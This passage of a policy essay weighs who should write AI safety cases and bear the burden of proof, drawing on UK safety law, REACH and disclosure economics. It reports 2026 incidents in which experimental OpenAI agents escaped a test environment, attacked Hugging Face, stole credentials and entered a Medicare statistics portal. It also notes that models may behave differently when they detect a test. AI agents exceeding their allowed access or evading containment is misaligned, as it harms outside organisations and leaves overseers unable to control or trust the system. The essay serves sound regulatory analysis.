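Section 40 of the 1974 Act, which makes an accused employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more, is a closer precedent because it concerns whether a firm did enough about a risk. Green (2021), in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*, observes that the wording does not settle whether this burden is legal or purely evidential. A legal burden requires the defence to convince the court. HSE's *Proving the offence* explains that under a purely evidential burden, the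 defence only has to raise enough evidence for the court to consider the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The Court of Appeal answered the question in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes the accident. David Davies, who ran a plant hire firm, told a subcontractor he could go home, then shouted to another man to bring a JCB digger down to the workshop. The driver reversed it with a poor view behind him and crushed the subcontractor against a truck. Davies argued that his shouted instruction and the digger's flashing lights should have been warning enough. The judge told the jury that he bore the legal burden of proof, and the jury convicted him. The court fined him £15,000 and ordered him to pay about £22,500 in costs.

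Davies appealed on the ground that the burden infringed the presumption of innocence. The appeal judges admitted that it did to some extent, since a jury might convict while it still had a reasonable doubt. They upheld it all the same, as justified, necessary and proportionate. Their judgment is summarised in the Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), and the reasons were

- that the Act is regulatory, and duty holders have chosen to go into business, probably for gain, and must accept the controls that come with it,
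- that the prosecution first has to prove that the accused owed the duty and that the safety standard was not met,
- that the accused will know the facts on which the defence depends,
- that without the legal burden the trial would turn on what the authorities said should have been done, and that in complicated cases only the accused might have the relevant expertise,
- and that the accused did not face prison.

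Two of these concern knowledge, but of different kinds. Lord Justice Tuckey, who gave the judgment, said that the defendant is "the only person who really knows when and what he has done" about the risk. That is knowledge of the firm's own history, which a developer certainly has. The other kind, expertise, is knowledge of what more could have been done, and a developer may have more of it than anyone else and still not have enough. Neither kind was scarce in Davies's yard, where any juror could imagine somebody standing behind the digger to guide it.

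The House of Lords approved *Davies* in *Chargot* (2008). Lord Hope thought *Davies* was essentially right, though he had difficulty with some of its reasoning. His own explanation, quoted in *Don't mention rights* (2008), relied mainly on the employer's position. He contrasted a person caught carrying drugs, who might have no idea what was in the bag, with traders in counterfeit goods, who could reasonably be expected to take some care about where the goods came from. He put employers with the traders because they can be expected to accept the Act's general principles and "to have the means of fulfilling that responsibility". This argument rests on the employer's power and choice, and it would also cover an employer who knew rather little.

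*Chargot* concerned a dumper truck driver whose death nobody saw. Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011) notes that the cause of the accident remained unknown, and that the prosecution only had to prove that the employer had not achieved the result the Act requires. So the employer can bear the burden of proof even when neither side knows what went wrong. That rule would be hard to defend if the employer's greater knowledge were its only justification.

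CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* quotes a judge who disagreed with the reversal, saw no "pressing social need" for it and thought it would leave the prosecution with only formal, uncontroversial matters to prove. The reply in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, another case summary, is that proving these matters is not a formality because the cause of an accident may be debatable, but this reply is weaker after *Chargot*.

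The best argument against the knowledge reason came in the *AH Ltd* case, after a nursing home resident died of scalding in a bath. The prosecution alleged that the bath's temperature valve was the wrong type, defective and unserviced. The company's lawyer argued that inspectors now have ample powers to find out what happened, as the volume of prosecution material showed. He added that both sides call expert witnesses in virtually every such trial, and that whether more was practicable is an objective question that does not depend on what the accused knew. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal because *Chargot* bound it, so it did not have to decide whether he was right. If he was, the knowledge gap in ordinary safety prosecutions has narrowed considerably since 1974, but the burden has not changed. Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years in 2008, which removed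 the last of the *Davies* reasons, and Lord Hope still thought the burden proportionate.

### "No data, no market"

Section 40 applies after something has gone wrong, whereas REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, applies before a company sells anything. REACH took effect in 2007 and replaced a system in which public authorities had to assess existing chemicals one at a time. About 100,000 chemicals were listed as sold before 1981, and the authorities had put 141 of them on priority lists for assessment. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", forbids making or selling a substance that has not been registered as the law requires.

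At ten tonnes a year or more, the company also has to write a chemical safety report. If the substance is hazardous, the report must cover how people and the environment will be exposed and show that the company's measures adequately control the risk. The report is close to a safety case, and the same company controls the substance, writes the report and cannot sell the substance if the dossier is missing.

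For many of the old chemicals that REACH covered, the data did not exist anywhere, so the problem was not that manufacturers knew something regulators didn't. The law made manufacturers pay to find out, under threat of losing the market. This supports giving the burden to whoever can cheaply produce new knowledge, which is often the firm that makes the product. That argument suits AI better than the usual one, which gives the burden to whoever already knows most, because much of what a safety case would need is research that nobody has done yet.

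REACH puts the burden of proof on the authorities for some decisions and on companies for others. To restrict a substance across the Union, the authorities must prepare a dossier showing an unacceptable risk. For a listed substance of very high concern, the company needs an authorisation, and must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The burden shifts to the company as the substance becomes more worrying. Manufacturers presumably know no more about these substances than about others, so the reason for the shift must be the potential harm.

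### Three awkward cases

The three jobs usually go to the same firm, so it is hard to tell from ordinary cases whether the reasons for assigning them differ. It is easier to tell from arrangements where the knowledge, the power and the writing are split between different parties.

Suppose a company buys a plant it barely understands and pays a consultant to write the safety case. The consultant may soon know more about the plant's dangers than anyone on the staff. If the burden of proof followed knowledge, it would pass to the consultant, who cannot repair anything and will leave within months. The operator should plainly keep both the duty to control the risk and the burden of proving that it is controlled. Whether the operator should also have to write the case is less clear. A consultant may do it better, provided the operator's staff supply the facts and can follow the result. The operator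 has a strong reason to insist on its staff's involvement because, on Cullen's account of the offshore rules, it can be prosecuted for departing from procedures in its own case, whoever drafted them.

In another arrangement, the regulator writes the case from data that the firm must supply. The Robens committee's experts on toxic chemicals would have done something like this in doubtful cases. The burden of proof would probably still have to fall on the firm, so that the system does not go ahead if the data leave the regulator unsure. Otherwise the firm would gain from the regulator's ignorance and have a reason to supply thin data. A regulator that writes the case also has to find somebody else to review it. And if some of a developer's knowledge is tacit, as Buhl and colleagues say, an official working from files will miss some of what the developer knows. The developer is therefore usually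 the better author. But this is a judgement about cost and quality, and a well-staffed institute might reasonably take over a single part, such as the claim that a model cannot help to make a biological weapon.

Open-weight models are the hardest of these cases. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, modify and run them. When a hospital software firm adapts such a model, the original developer knows how it trained the model but can no longer change or recall the copies, while the firm controls its own product but knows very little about the model inside it.

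The peculiar-knowledge rule would not shift the burden to the software firm. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2015) reports an American appeal over how a shipping container was loaded. The court refused to shift the burden to one company, Plano, which knew nothing about the loading, even though it had closer ties than its opponents to the foreign firms that did. A developer's customer is in much the same position as Plano.

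Lord Hope's comparison with the traders supports the opposite conclusion, and it seems the better guide. The software firm chose this model and could have chosen another, so it should have to prove that its product is safe in hospitals. It should write the part of the case about its own changes and its users. Only the original developer could easily write about the training and the dangerous capabilities. The developer should also have the burden of justifying its decision to publish the weights, and should have to do so before publication, while it still has some control. REACH divides the work in roughly this way. A supplier's safety report covers the uses it has identified, and a customer that uses the substance outside those conditions generally has to write its own report. If the developer of a free model supplies nothing, the software firm may be unable to make its case and would then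 have to buy a better-documented model. That is hard on small firms, but otherwise patients would bear the risk of using a product whose safety is in doubt.

### The burden of proof for AI

The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues, like Buhl and colleagues, that a system should be presumed unsafe until someone shows otherwise. It opposes the view of some people who test AI models, who seemed to assume that a model was safe if testers could not find evidence of danger. It mentions people who thought companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals, an independent testing group, found nothing wrong with it. The essay proposes that developers provide evidence that their models are safe and that a government body, or one the government approves, review that evidence.

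The essay's main reason is the size of the stakes. The worst outcome is the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and the gain from going faster is getting safe AI a few years or decades earlier. This is a version of the fairness argument, and it depends on how likely the worst outcome is, not on a knowledge gap.

The essay also argues that tests may miss dangers, especially if a model has an incentive to hide them. If so, the developer may know as little as the auditor. This makes the burden of proof more important, because it decides who loses when nobody knows, but it is no reason to think that the developer will write a good safety case. Finally, the essay expects independent auditors to have less money, expertise and access than developers, and concludes that developers should therefore have the burden. This is almost exactly premise 2, and it is the weakest of the three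 reasons. One could instead give auditors funding and access, as Congress did for parents.

Some readers of the essay objected to the word "proof". They said nobody knows what a proof of safety for an advanced model would look like, so demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt would in effect ban AI development. One of them preferred "burden of evidence" and expected that, in practice, a company would report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model without finding a problem.

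They were right that nobody can prove such a thing with certainty, but a burden of proof does not require certainty. Davies only had to show on the balance of probabilities that he could not have done more. The burden is separate from how convincing the argument must be, so a government can put the burden on developers and still choose a standard that some of them can meet. The new phrase is risky because it sounds like the evidential burden that Davies asked for, under which the accused raises some evidence and the other side must then disprove it. A developer could meet that burden by reporting a month of unsuccessful attacks, and the regulator would again have to prove danger. The court in *Davies* thought this might make enforcement impossible in complex cases.

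People still disagree about which standard to use. A careful firm can meet "reasonably practicable" even if the remaining risk is high, because that standard compares the firm with what it could have done. "Safe enough" refers to the risk itself, and perhaps nobody can meet it for the most capable models. The essay accepts this and says that until companies can show safety, "we should err on the side of caution". Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will see this as giving up a lot for little benefit.

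The essay's comparison with medicines shows that drawback. The US Food and Drug Administration makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. Critics blame the agency both for approving a Covid vaccine later than Britain did and for approving an Alzheimer's drug too readily. Caution meant to protect patients harms those who wait for a good medicine, so the people exposed to a risk do not always gain when the firm bears the burden of proof. The fairness argument is strongest for risks that could kill many people who never used the product, and weaker for harms that fall mainly on willing customers.

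Another objection is that regulators may ask for the wrong evidence. Checking a trained model for deception is hard because the model may be trying to avoid detection, and it may be easier to train a model in a way that does not produce deception. If regulators accepted only the results of behavioural tests, a developer with a sound training method might never meet the burden of proof. Regulators could solve this by letting developers argue from the training process as well, which is a good reason for developers to write the case.

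The remaining worry is that a strict burden would slow careful firms first, because they will stop when they cannot meet the standard, and a less scrupulous rival may then reach advanced AI before them. This is a strong objection to voluntary commitments, which bind only the firms that keep them, and to national laws that foreign rivals can ignore. It is much weaker against a burden that applies to every firm and has an effective reviewer. REACH partly avoids the problem because it covers importers as well as European manufacturers, so a company cannot avoid the rules by making the chemical abroad. A similar rule could cover AI models that foreign companies sell, but not a model that a foreign developer trains and uses only inside the company.

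## What developers know that regulators do not, and what neither knows

Outsiders know least about the models a company trains and uses only in-house. According to premise 1, the company that creates such a model knows most about it. The incidents of 2026 provide a test of this claim.

A company may "know" a fact because it is in the company's files, because its engineers have an intuitive sense of it, or only in the sense that it could find out within a month. Nobody knows some facts about frontier models, including the people who built them. A written argument can pass on only some of this knowledge, so premise 1 needs a separate test for each kind.

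### Four kinds of knowledge

Internal evidence is what a developer holds and does not publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies report more to governments and lists the kinds of internal evidence they hold: the data and reward functions behind current and upcoming training runs, safety test results, signs of dangerous capabilities, statistics on how people use a model, records of incidents and near misses, and cases where a company's own safety procedures failed or were not adopted. The work took place at Google DeepMind, and Markus Anderljung also co-wrote both of the 2024 papers that make the argument from the knowledge gap, so this paper adds detail to that argument more than independent support.

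A developer could hand over all of this if it chose to, or if a law required it, but a summary would often leave out important details. Kolt and colleagues think outsiders can understand a model trained on human feedback only if they get detailed information about the feedback, the system that turned it into rewards, and the behaviour that resulted. A reviewer would learn almost nothing if the developer wrote only "we trained the model with human feedback" in its safety case, so the developer would have to attach the records.

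Tacit knowledge is harder to hand over. A tester who has worked with a model for months might see a surprisingly low score on a cyber test, suspect a clumsy prompt, try another, and see the score double. The safety case can report the second score, but it cannot convey her sense that the first was wrong. A reviewer who sees only a low score cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the tester failed to draw it out.

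It is hard to say how much tacit knowledge matters, because a survey of documents misses what people cannot write down. Tacit knowledge also belongs to people more than to companies, so a government institute that hires several of a developer's testers gets much of their skill at once, though their feel for a particular model will go out of date when the next one arrives.

Discoverable facts are those that nobody yet knows but that the developer could establish more easily than anyone else, because it has the weights, the computing power and the logs. One example is whether a month of extra training on biology papers would push a model over a red line. An outside evaluator could try to find out, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the obstacles. A model may change significantly in the 20 business days before its release,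 so the version outsiders test may differ too much from the one customers get. Giving outsiders longer takes up more of the company's attention and may delay the release.

Searching old records is another example. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI began searching its past training and testing runs for others. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes and costs more than US$500,000 a day, using about 7,000 of the specialised chips that run AI models. Few regulators could afford such a search, and none could start one without the developer's records.

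Finally, there are questions that nobody can answer. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its output improves, and nobody writes down the rules that the model ends up following. Its developer can see every parameter and still be unable to say why it refused one request and granted another, or whether it behaves the same way when it has no reason to think that anyone is watching. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues described future, more capable systems as "poorly understood" and said that researchers did not yet know how to assure their safety reliably.

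| Kind of knowledge | Example | Who knows it | Could a written case convey it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evidence | Training data, test transcripts, incident logs, how staff use a model in-house | The developer, if an employee has read the records | Yes, with the records attached |
| Tacit knowledge | How to get a model to show everything it can do | Individual employees, and people who used to work there | Only its results |
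| Discoverable facts | Whether extra training would give a model a dangerous ability | Nobody yet, but the developer can find out most cheaply | Yes, after the developer has done the work |
| Open questions | Why a model behaves as it does, and whether it will go on doing so | Nobody | Only as an admitted uncertainty |

These categories overlap, which mattered a great deal in 2026. A test transcript that no employee has opened is internal evidence because the company has it, but its contents are still discoverable facts.

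### How large the gap is

Outsiders can estimate, at least roughly, how much internal evidence they are missing, but they have little hope of doing so for the other kinds of evidence.

Perhaps the broadest expert judgement is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel of nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to CADE Project's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, developers often keep key information proprietary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to put risk management requirements into law. Regulators can therefore lack information that developers have. The summary also notes that tests before release do not always predict how a system behaves in real use, so developers' own tests leave some things unknown to them as well.

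*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures the gap by scoring companies out of 100 on what they publish about their flagship models, on topics from training data to economic impact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and what happens after release.

The fall was probably smaller than it looks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria. That edition also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, but their addition does not explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31.

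The differences between companies are more informative for premise 1. Stanford University (2025) reports that the 13 companies fell into three groups, which scored around 75, 35 and 15. If the technology made these facts hard to share, the scores would be closer together. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" matters, meaning what goes into building a model. Business customers may be asking for this information, or these companies may lose less by disclosing it. Either way, much of the gap in internal evidence exists because some companies choose not to publish, and a disclosure law could narrow it without safety cases.

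The index measures what the public can read, so a government institute with confidential access may know considerably more than the scores suggest. It covers flagship models, but a company's most capable model may be one it has not released or announced.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found mounting evidence that companies already use AI systems internally, sometimes long before the public sees them. OpenAI, for instance, reported spending six months on safety research and risk assessment before releasing GPT-4. The paper also argued that companies may have strong reasons to keep their best future systems to themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them in-house, and a fifth expected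 public release. The sample is small and the answers are predictions, but the participants work in the field. One expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach the cheaper models that they sell.

In that case the public would know only the student models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that people should worry about any model a company uses internally, released or not, because the concern depends on how much autonomy the model gets and what controls surround it. But it singles out unreleased models as especially hard to assess, which also makes it hard to judge what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

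Regulators can do little to close this gap by asking developers questions, because they would need to know what to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls this problem circular, because regulators need information for oversight that they could compel developers to provide only through oversight. They cannot determine on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Internal models also affect public ones, since companies use their best systems to speed up research on later models.

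People who forecast AI progress from outside face the same limit. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 AI systems, uses only public evidence and acknowledges that private test results and training records "may be much denser". Outsiders can say little more than that without access to the private data.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, offers one of the few direct comparisons between what a developer told the public and what it told an official. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators there had been more than 80. The figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. If it is right, the public knew of at most about a third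 of the incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that even the investigators did not get the details, and that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes that account. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), a spokesman said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

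### Hugging Face, July 2026

All these studies assume that the developer has the information that outsiders lack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days attacking another company, and for about a week afterwards that company knew more about the attack than OpenAI did.

When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, its staff had already stopped the intrusion, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events and told the police. They knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out, but not that the main model involved was an experimental one that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards. They thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an unrestricted model that anyone can download.

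The dates on OpenAI's side come from a timeline that the software developer Simon Willison relayed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Detects the intrusion around the end of this period | Has not recognised that its agents are attacking another company |
| 16 July | Announces the attack without knowing whose agents did it | Contacts Hugging Face to ask whether the attack affected it |
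| 19 July | Has already cancelled the stolen credentials | Finds an attack on its own internal systems and traces it to its cyber tests |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that the credentials are already cancelled | Calls about Hugging Face credentials found in its own investigation, and realises that the two incidents are one |
| 21 July | | Publishes its first statement |

OpenAI's first statement made the discovery sound more evenly shared. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the statement said that OpenAI's security team discovered the anomalous activity, Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems, and then the two teams made contact. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts can be partly true. OpenAI did find trouble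 in its own network, but three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and it learned where else the agents had been only by talking to Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face learned whose models were responsible ten days after the attack.

OpenAI had the record of what its agents did and wrote, which Hugging Face could not see, while Hugging Face had the record of what happened on its own machines. Neither company could have given a full account on 16 July. If OpenAI had written a safety case that week about how well its test environment contained its models, the case would have been false, though the people who wrote it would have believed it.

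Whether OpenAI should have known earlier is in dispute. According to CyberScoop, the company's technical report of 26 August said that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. OpenAI had asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). What the public knows about the earlier two months therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

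California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents were getting out. The difference matters a lot for premise 1. If staff ignored the signs, the creator of the risk knew about it but lacked the will to act. If they missed the signs, the creator had the evidence but did not know what it meant. OpenAI's report called the attack the first known case of its kind, which makes it easier to believe that staff missed the signs, though two months is a long time to miss them.

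### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The other case went unnoticed for much longer, this time by the victim as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened, based on almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and messages that became public in parliament on 23 November 2026. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

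By 12 August, 54 days after the Medicare breach, OpenAI's security team had written it up internally, following a search through billions of past test and training runs. During those weeks the company had the record but, as far as anyone has shown, nobody there had read it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to look only because of Hugging Face. That company had caught OpenAI's agents doing something else.

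For the next four weeks, the Australian government did not know what OpenAI knew. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Its staff read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

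This is the knowledge gap that advocates of safety cases have in mind, and for those four weeks premise 1 was entirely true. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that without the company's email the breach might never have come to light, Information Age reports. But more thorough documentation would not have helped, because somebody at OpenAI had already written it down. Kwon explained in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that people had treated it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. As in the factories that the Robens committee described, the people who knew about the problem apparently weren't the ones who could act on it.

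OpenAI has since become quicker to detect and report breaches. Kwon said that the company now monitors training runs in real time, and it told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. California's complaint, as IBTimes UK summarises it, describes an episode on 20 September in which OpenAI detected an escaping agent within minutes, though the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. Detection time fell from 54 days to a few minutes in three months because OpenAI decided to look at records it already had.

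OpenAI is still searching its runs back to November 2025, so the list may grow. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said. Probably only Anthropic could have made that search, and the committee had little choice but to trust him. A company that never searched could also truthfully say it had found nothing, and a company may have reasons to prefer not to search.

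### What others know better

A developer knows its model, but the danger also depends on what people do with the model and what they could do without it, and governments often know more about both. Suppose a model gives a detailed answer about growing a dangerous bacterium. Its developer can record the answer exactly, but how much the answer would help a terrorist depends on which steps real weapons programmes fail at. Government staff are the most likely to know this. They are also the most likely to know which groups are currently trying to make such weapons and what equipment they have. Much of this knowledge is often secret.

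Kolt and colleagues accept part of this. They favour reporting partly because it would help with the risks that governments are best placed to address, and they expect that national security experts who learned of a new biological or cyber capability might propose further tests. On this view, developers should report to the government because it can make more sense of the information. A developer that writes its safety case without secret knowledge may put its red lines in the wrong place, even if its staff are honest and skilful. A government could correct the lines without explaining why, but the developer would then have to defend a limit it did not understand.

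But officials' knowledge of weapons does not help them foresee what kind of AI system is coming. Kolt and colleagues also point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models at all.

Users learn things that developers do not. While responding to an attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse it with commercial frontier models, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the material was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish the victim from the attacker. The staff switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. The providers had presumably tested their filters with care, but Hugging Face discovered that the filters could get in a defender's way, and it told the companies.

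Rival developers also have relevant knowledge, since a company with long experience of attacking its own models may know of weaknesses in everyone's. Kolt and colleagues propose encouraging companies to exchange such findings by sharing them only with companies that contribute. The public mostly knows about harm that has already happened. One database of AI incidents they describe held more than 2,000 reports in 2024 but did not track near misses, which usually only the developer can see.

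### Which kinds of knowledge the premise covers

Premise 1 is true of internal evidence if "knows" means "has". OpenAI had the Medicare record for 54 days, and in that time it could have argued sincerely and well that nothing of the sort had happened. An advocate could reply that the premise is only comparative, so the developer need only know more than the regulator, and the regulator knew nothing in those weeks either. That is correct, but it is a weak reason to trust what the developer writes. Between 16 and 20 July even the comparison failed, because Hugging Face knew more about the attack than the company whose agents had carried it out.

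Developers also have the most tacit knowledge of their models, which is probably the best reason for having their own staff do the testing. But they do not know the most about what an attacker needs or what goes wrong in a customer's business.

The premise that developers know most needs rewording for discoverable facts. The developer does not know these facts yet, but it can find them out at the lowest cost, as chemical companies can under REACH. A safety case that relies on this advantage should state what the developer searched for, how thoroughly it searched, and what it did not investigate. For example, "We found no escapes" means very little if the reader doesn't know how many runs were checked.

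The premise that developers know most is false for open questions, which may be the ones that matter most for the most capable models. If nobody knows whether a model would behave well when it could get away with behaving badly, the developer has no superior knowledge to use in a safety case. The developer can still bear the duty of control and the burden of proof.

The developer's advantage is greatest before release, when only the company has the model, and it shrinks once thousands of customers and researchers start to use it. Premise 1 is therefore strongest for models that never leave the company, but a reviewer is also least likely to notice the developer's mistakes in those cases.

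## When a duty to argue brings private knowledge into the open

Premise 3 says that having to write the safety case brings out the important things a developer knows about its model. Even if that happens inside the company, the developer can still leave some of them out of the version it gives the reviewer. Economists have studied this disclosure problem since around 1980, mostly with sellers and buyers in place of developers and regulators.

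Their best-known result favours premise 3. Under certain conditions a seller will tell the buyer everything it knows, including bad news, even if no law requires it. Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions.

### Why silence looks bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can disclose as much or as little as he likes but cannot lie, because a buyer can check the number afterwards. Suppose the label says "at least six". If there were seven apples, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that there are exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Because buyers assume the lowest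 number the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

The same reasoning works for ten developers whose models have safety scores from 1 to 10, if each developer knows only its own score and can prove it. If nobody published, a reviewer would have to assume every model scored the average, 5.5, so the developers with scores of 6 to 10 would do better to publish. The five silent developers then average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish too. The remaining three average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, and then the one with 2. Only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing, and by then the reviewer can work out its score anyway. Economists call this unravelling.

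*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for "persuasion games", in which an interested party tries to influence a decision by choosing what to report. One of Milgrom's examples is a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator. In the version he works out, a salesman can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

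Both results hold even without a competitor to keep the seller honest. Grossman thought this important because buyers know least about new products, which often have only one seller. An unreleased frontier model is an extreme case because only one company has it.

In these models, a legal duty to disclose adds nothing to laws against lying. The seller in Grossman's apple market discloses what he knows even without such a duty, because buyers hold silence against him. If safety cases bring out knowledge in this way, the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise matters more than who writes the safety case.

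Milgrom's game also has an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman, expecting this, reports nothing useful. Milgrom sets it aside as unnatural, because a buyer would be unlikely to ignore precise information about the product. But a regulator with too few specialists to read safety cases might ignore them. It would then probably receive vague cases, which would give it little reason to hire more specialists.

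Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision-maker who thinks strategically, and who is well informed about the relevant variables and what the interested party wants, may get all the relevant information without competition between parties. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, even competition is not generally enough.

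The case for having developers write the safety argument starts from the regulator's ignorance, which is awkward because a regulator has to know quite a lot to notice what the argument leaves out. For example, some models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and a reviewer who has never heard of this will not wonder why the safety case doesn't mention it.

Opposing interests can make up for some of this ignorance. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise Milgrom and Roberts, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, one of the parties wants it known. A safety case normally has one author, who wants to release the model. The third-party "risk case" that Buhl and colleagues suggest would add somebody with a reason to publish bad news, but an outsider has very little information to publish before release.

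### When there may be nothing to tell

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples in the box. If he might not have counted them, a box without a label could still be full. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye built a model on this idea in 1985, and a simple version of it shows how much bad news can stay hidden.

Suppose an AI model's safety is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability *h* the developer has evidence that proves the exact number, and otherwise it has none. It can publish its evidence or keep quiet, but it can't forge evidence or prove that it has none. The reviewer credits each silent developer with the average safety of all silent developers' models, and each developer wants as much credit as possible.

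A developer with evidence will publish if its number is above some cut-off *t*. Two groups therefore keep quiet. One is the share 1 − *h* that has no evidence, whose average safety is ½. The other is the share *ht* that has evidence and hides it, whose average is *t*/2. The average for both groups together is

[(1 − *h*) × ½ + *ht* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *h*) + *ht*].

A developer exactly at the cut-off gets the same credit whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal *t*. Rearranging gives

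*ht*² + 2(1 − *h*)*t* − (1 − *h*) = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is *t* = √(1 − *h*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *h*)).

If every developer has evidence, *h* is 1 and the cut-off is 0, so developers disclose all of it, as in the apple market. If some developers have no evidence, some bad news stays hidden.

| Chance that a developer has evidence (*h*) | Cut-off below which it hides the evidence (*t*) | Share of developers that keep quiet | Share of quiet developers that are hiding something |
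|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The reviewer judges the quiet developers correctly on average but is wrong about most of them individually. When 80 per cent of developers have evidence (*h* = 0.8), the reviewer credits every quiet developer with 0.31, although those hiding evidence average about 0.15 and those without any average 0.5. Developers without evidence are undervalued because others hide theirs. The problem shrinks slowly as *h* rises. Even if 99 developers in 100 have evidence, those of the 99 whose models fall in the worst 9 per cent of the range still do better to keep quiet.

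A developer may also want to seem less informed than it is. If the reviewer thinks only half of developers have evidence, a silent developer receives a credit of 0.41 instead of 0.31. The judges in *Edwards* found it hard to see how a court could establish who had known what, and the developer has a reason to make its own knowledge harder to establish.

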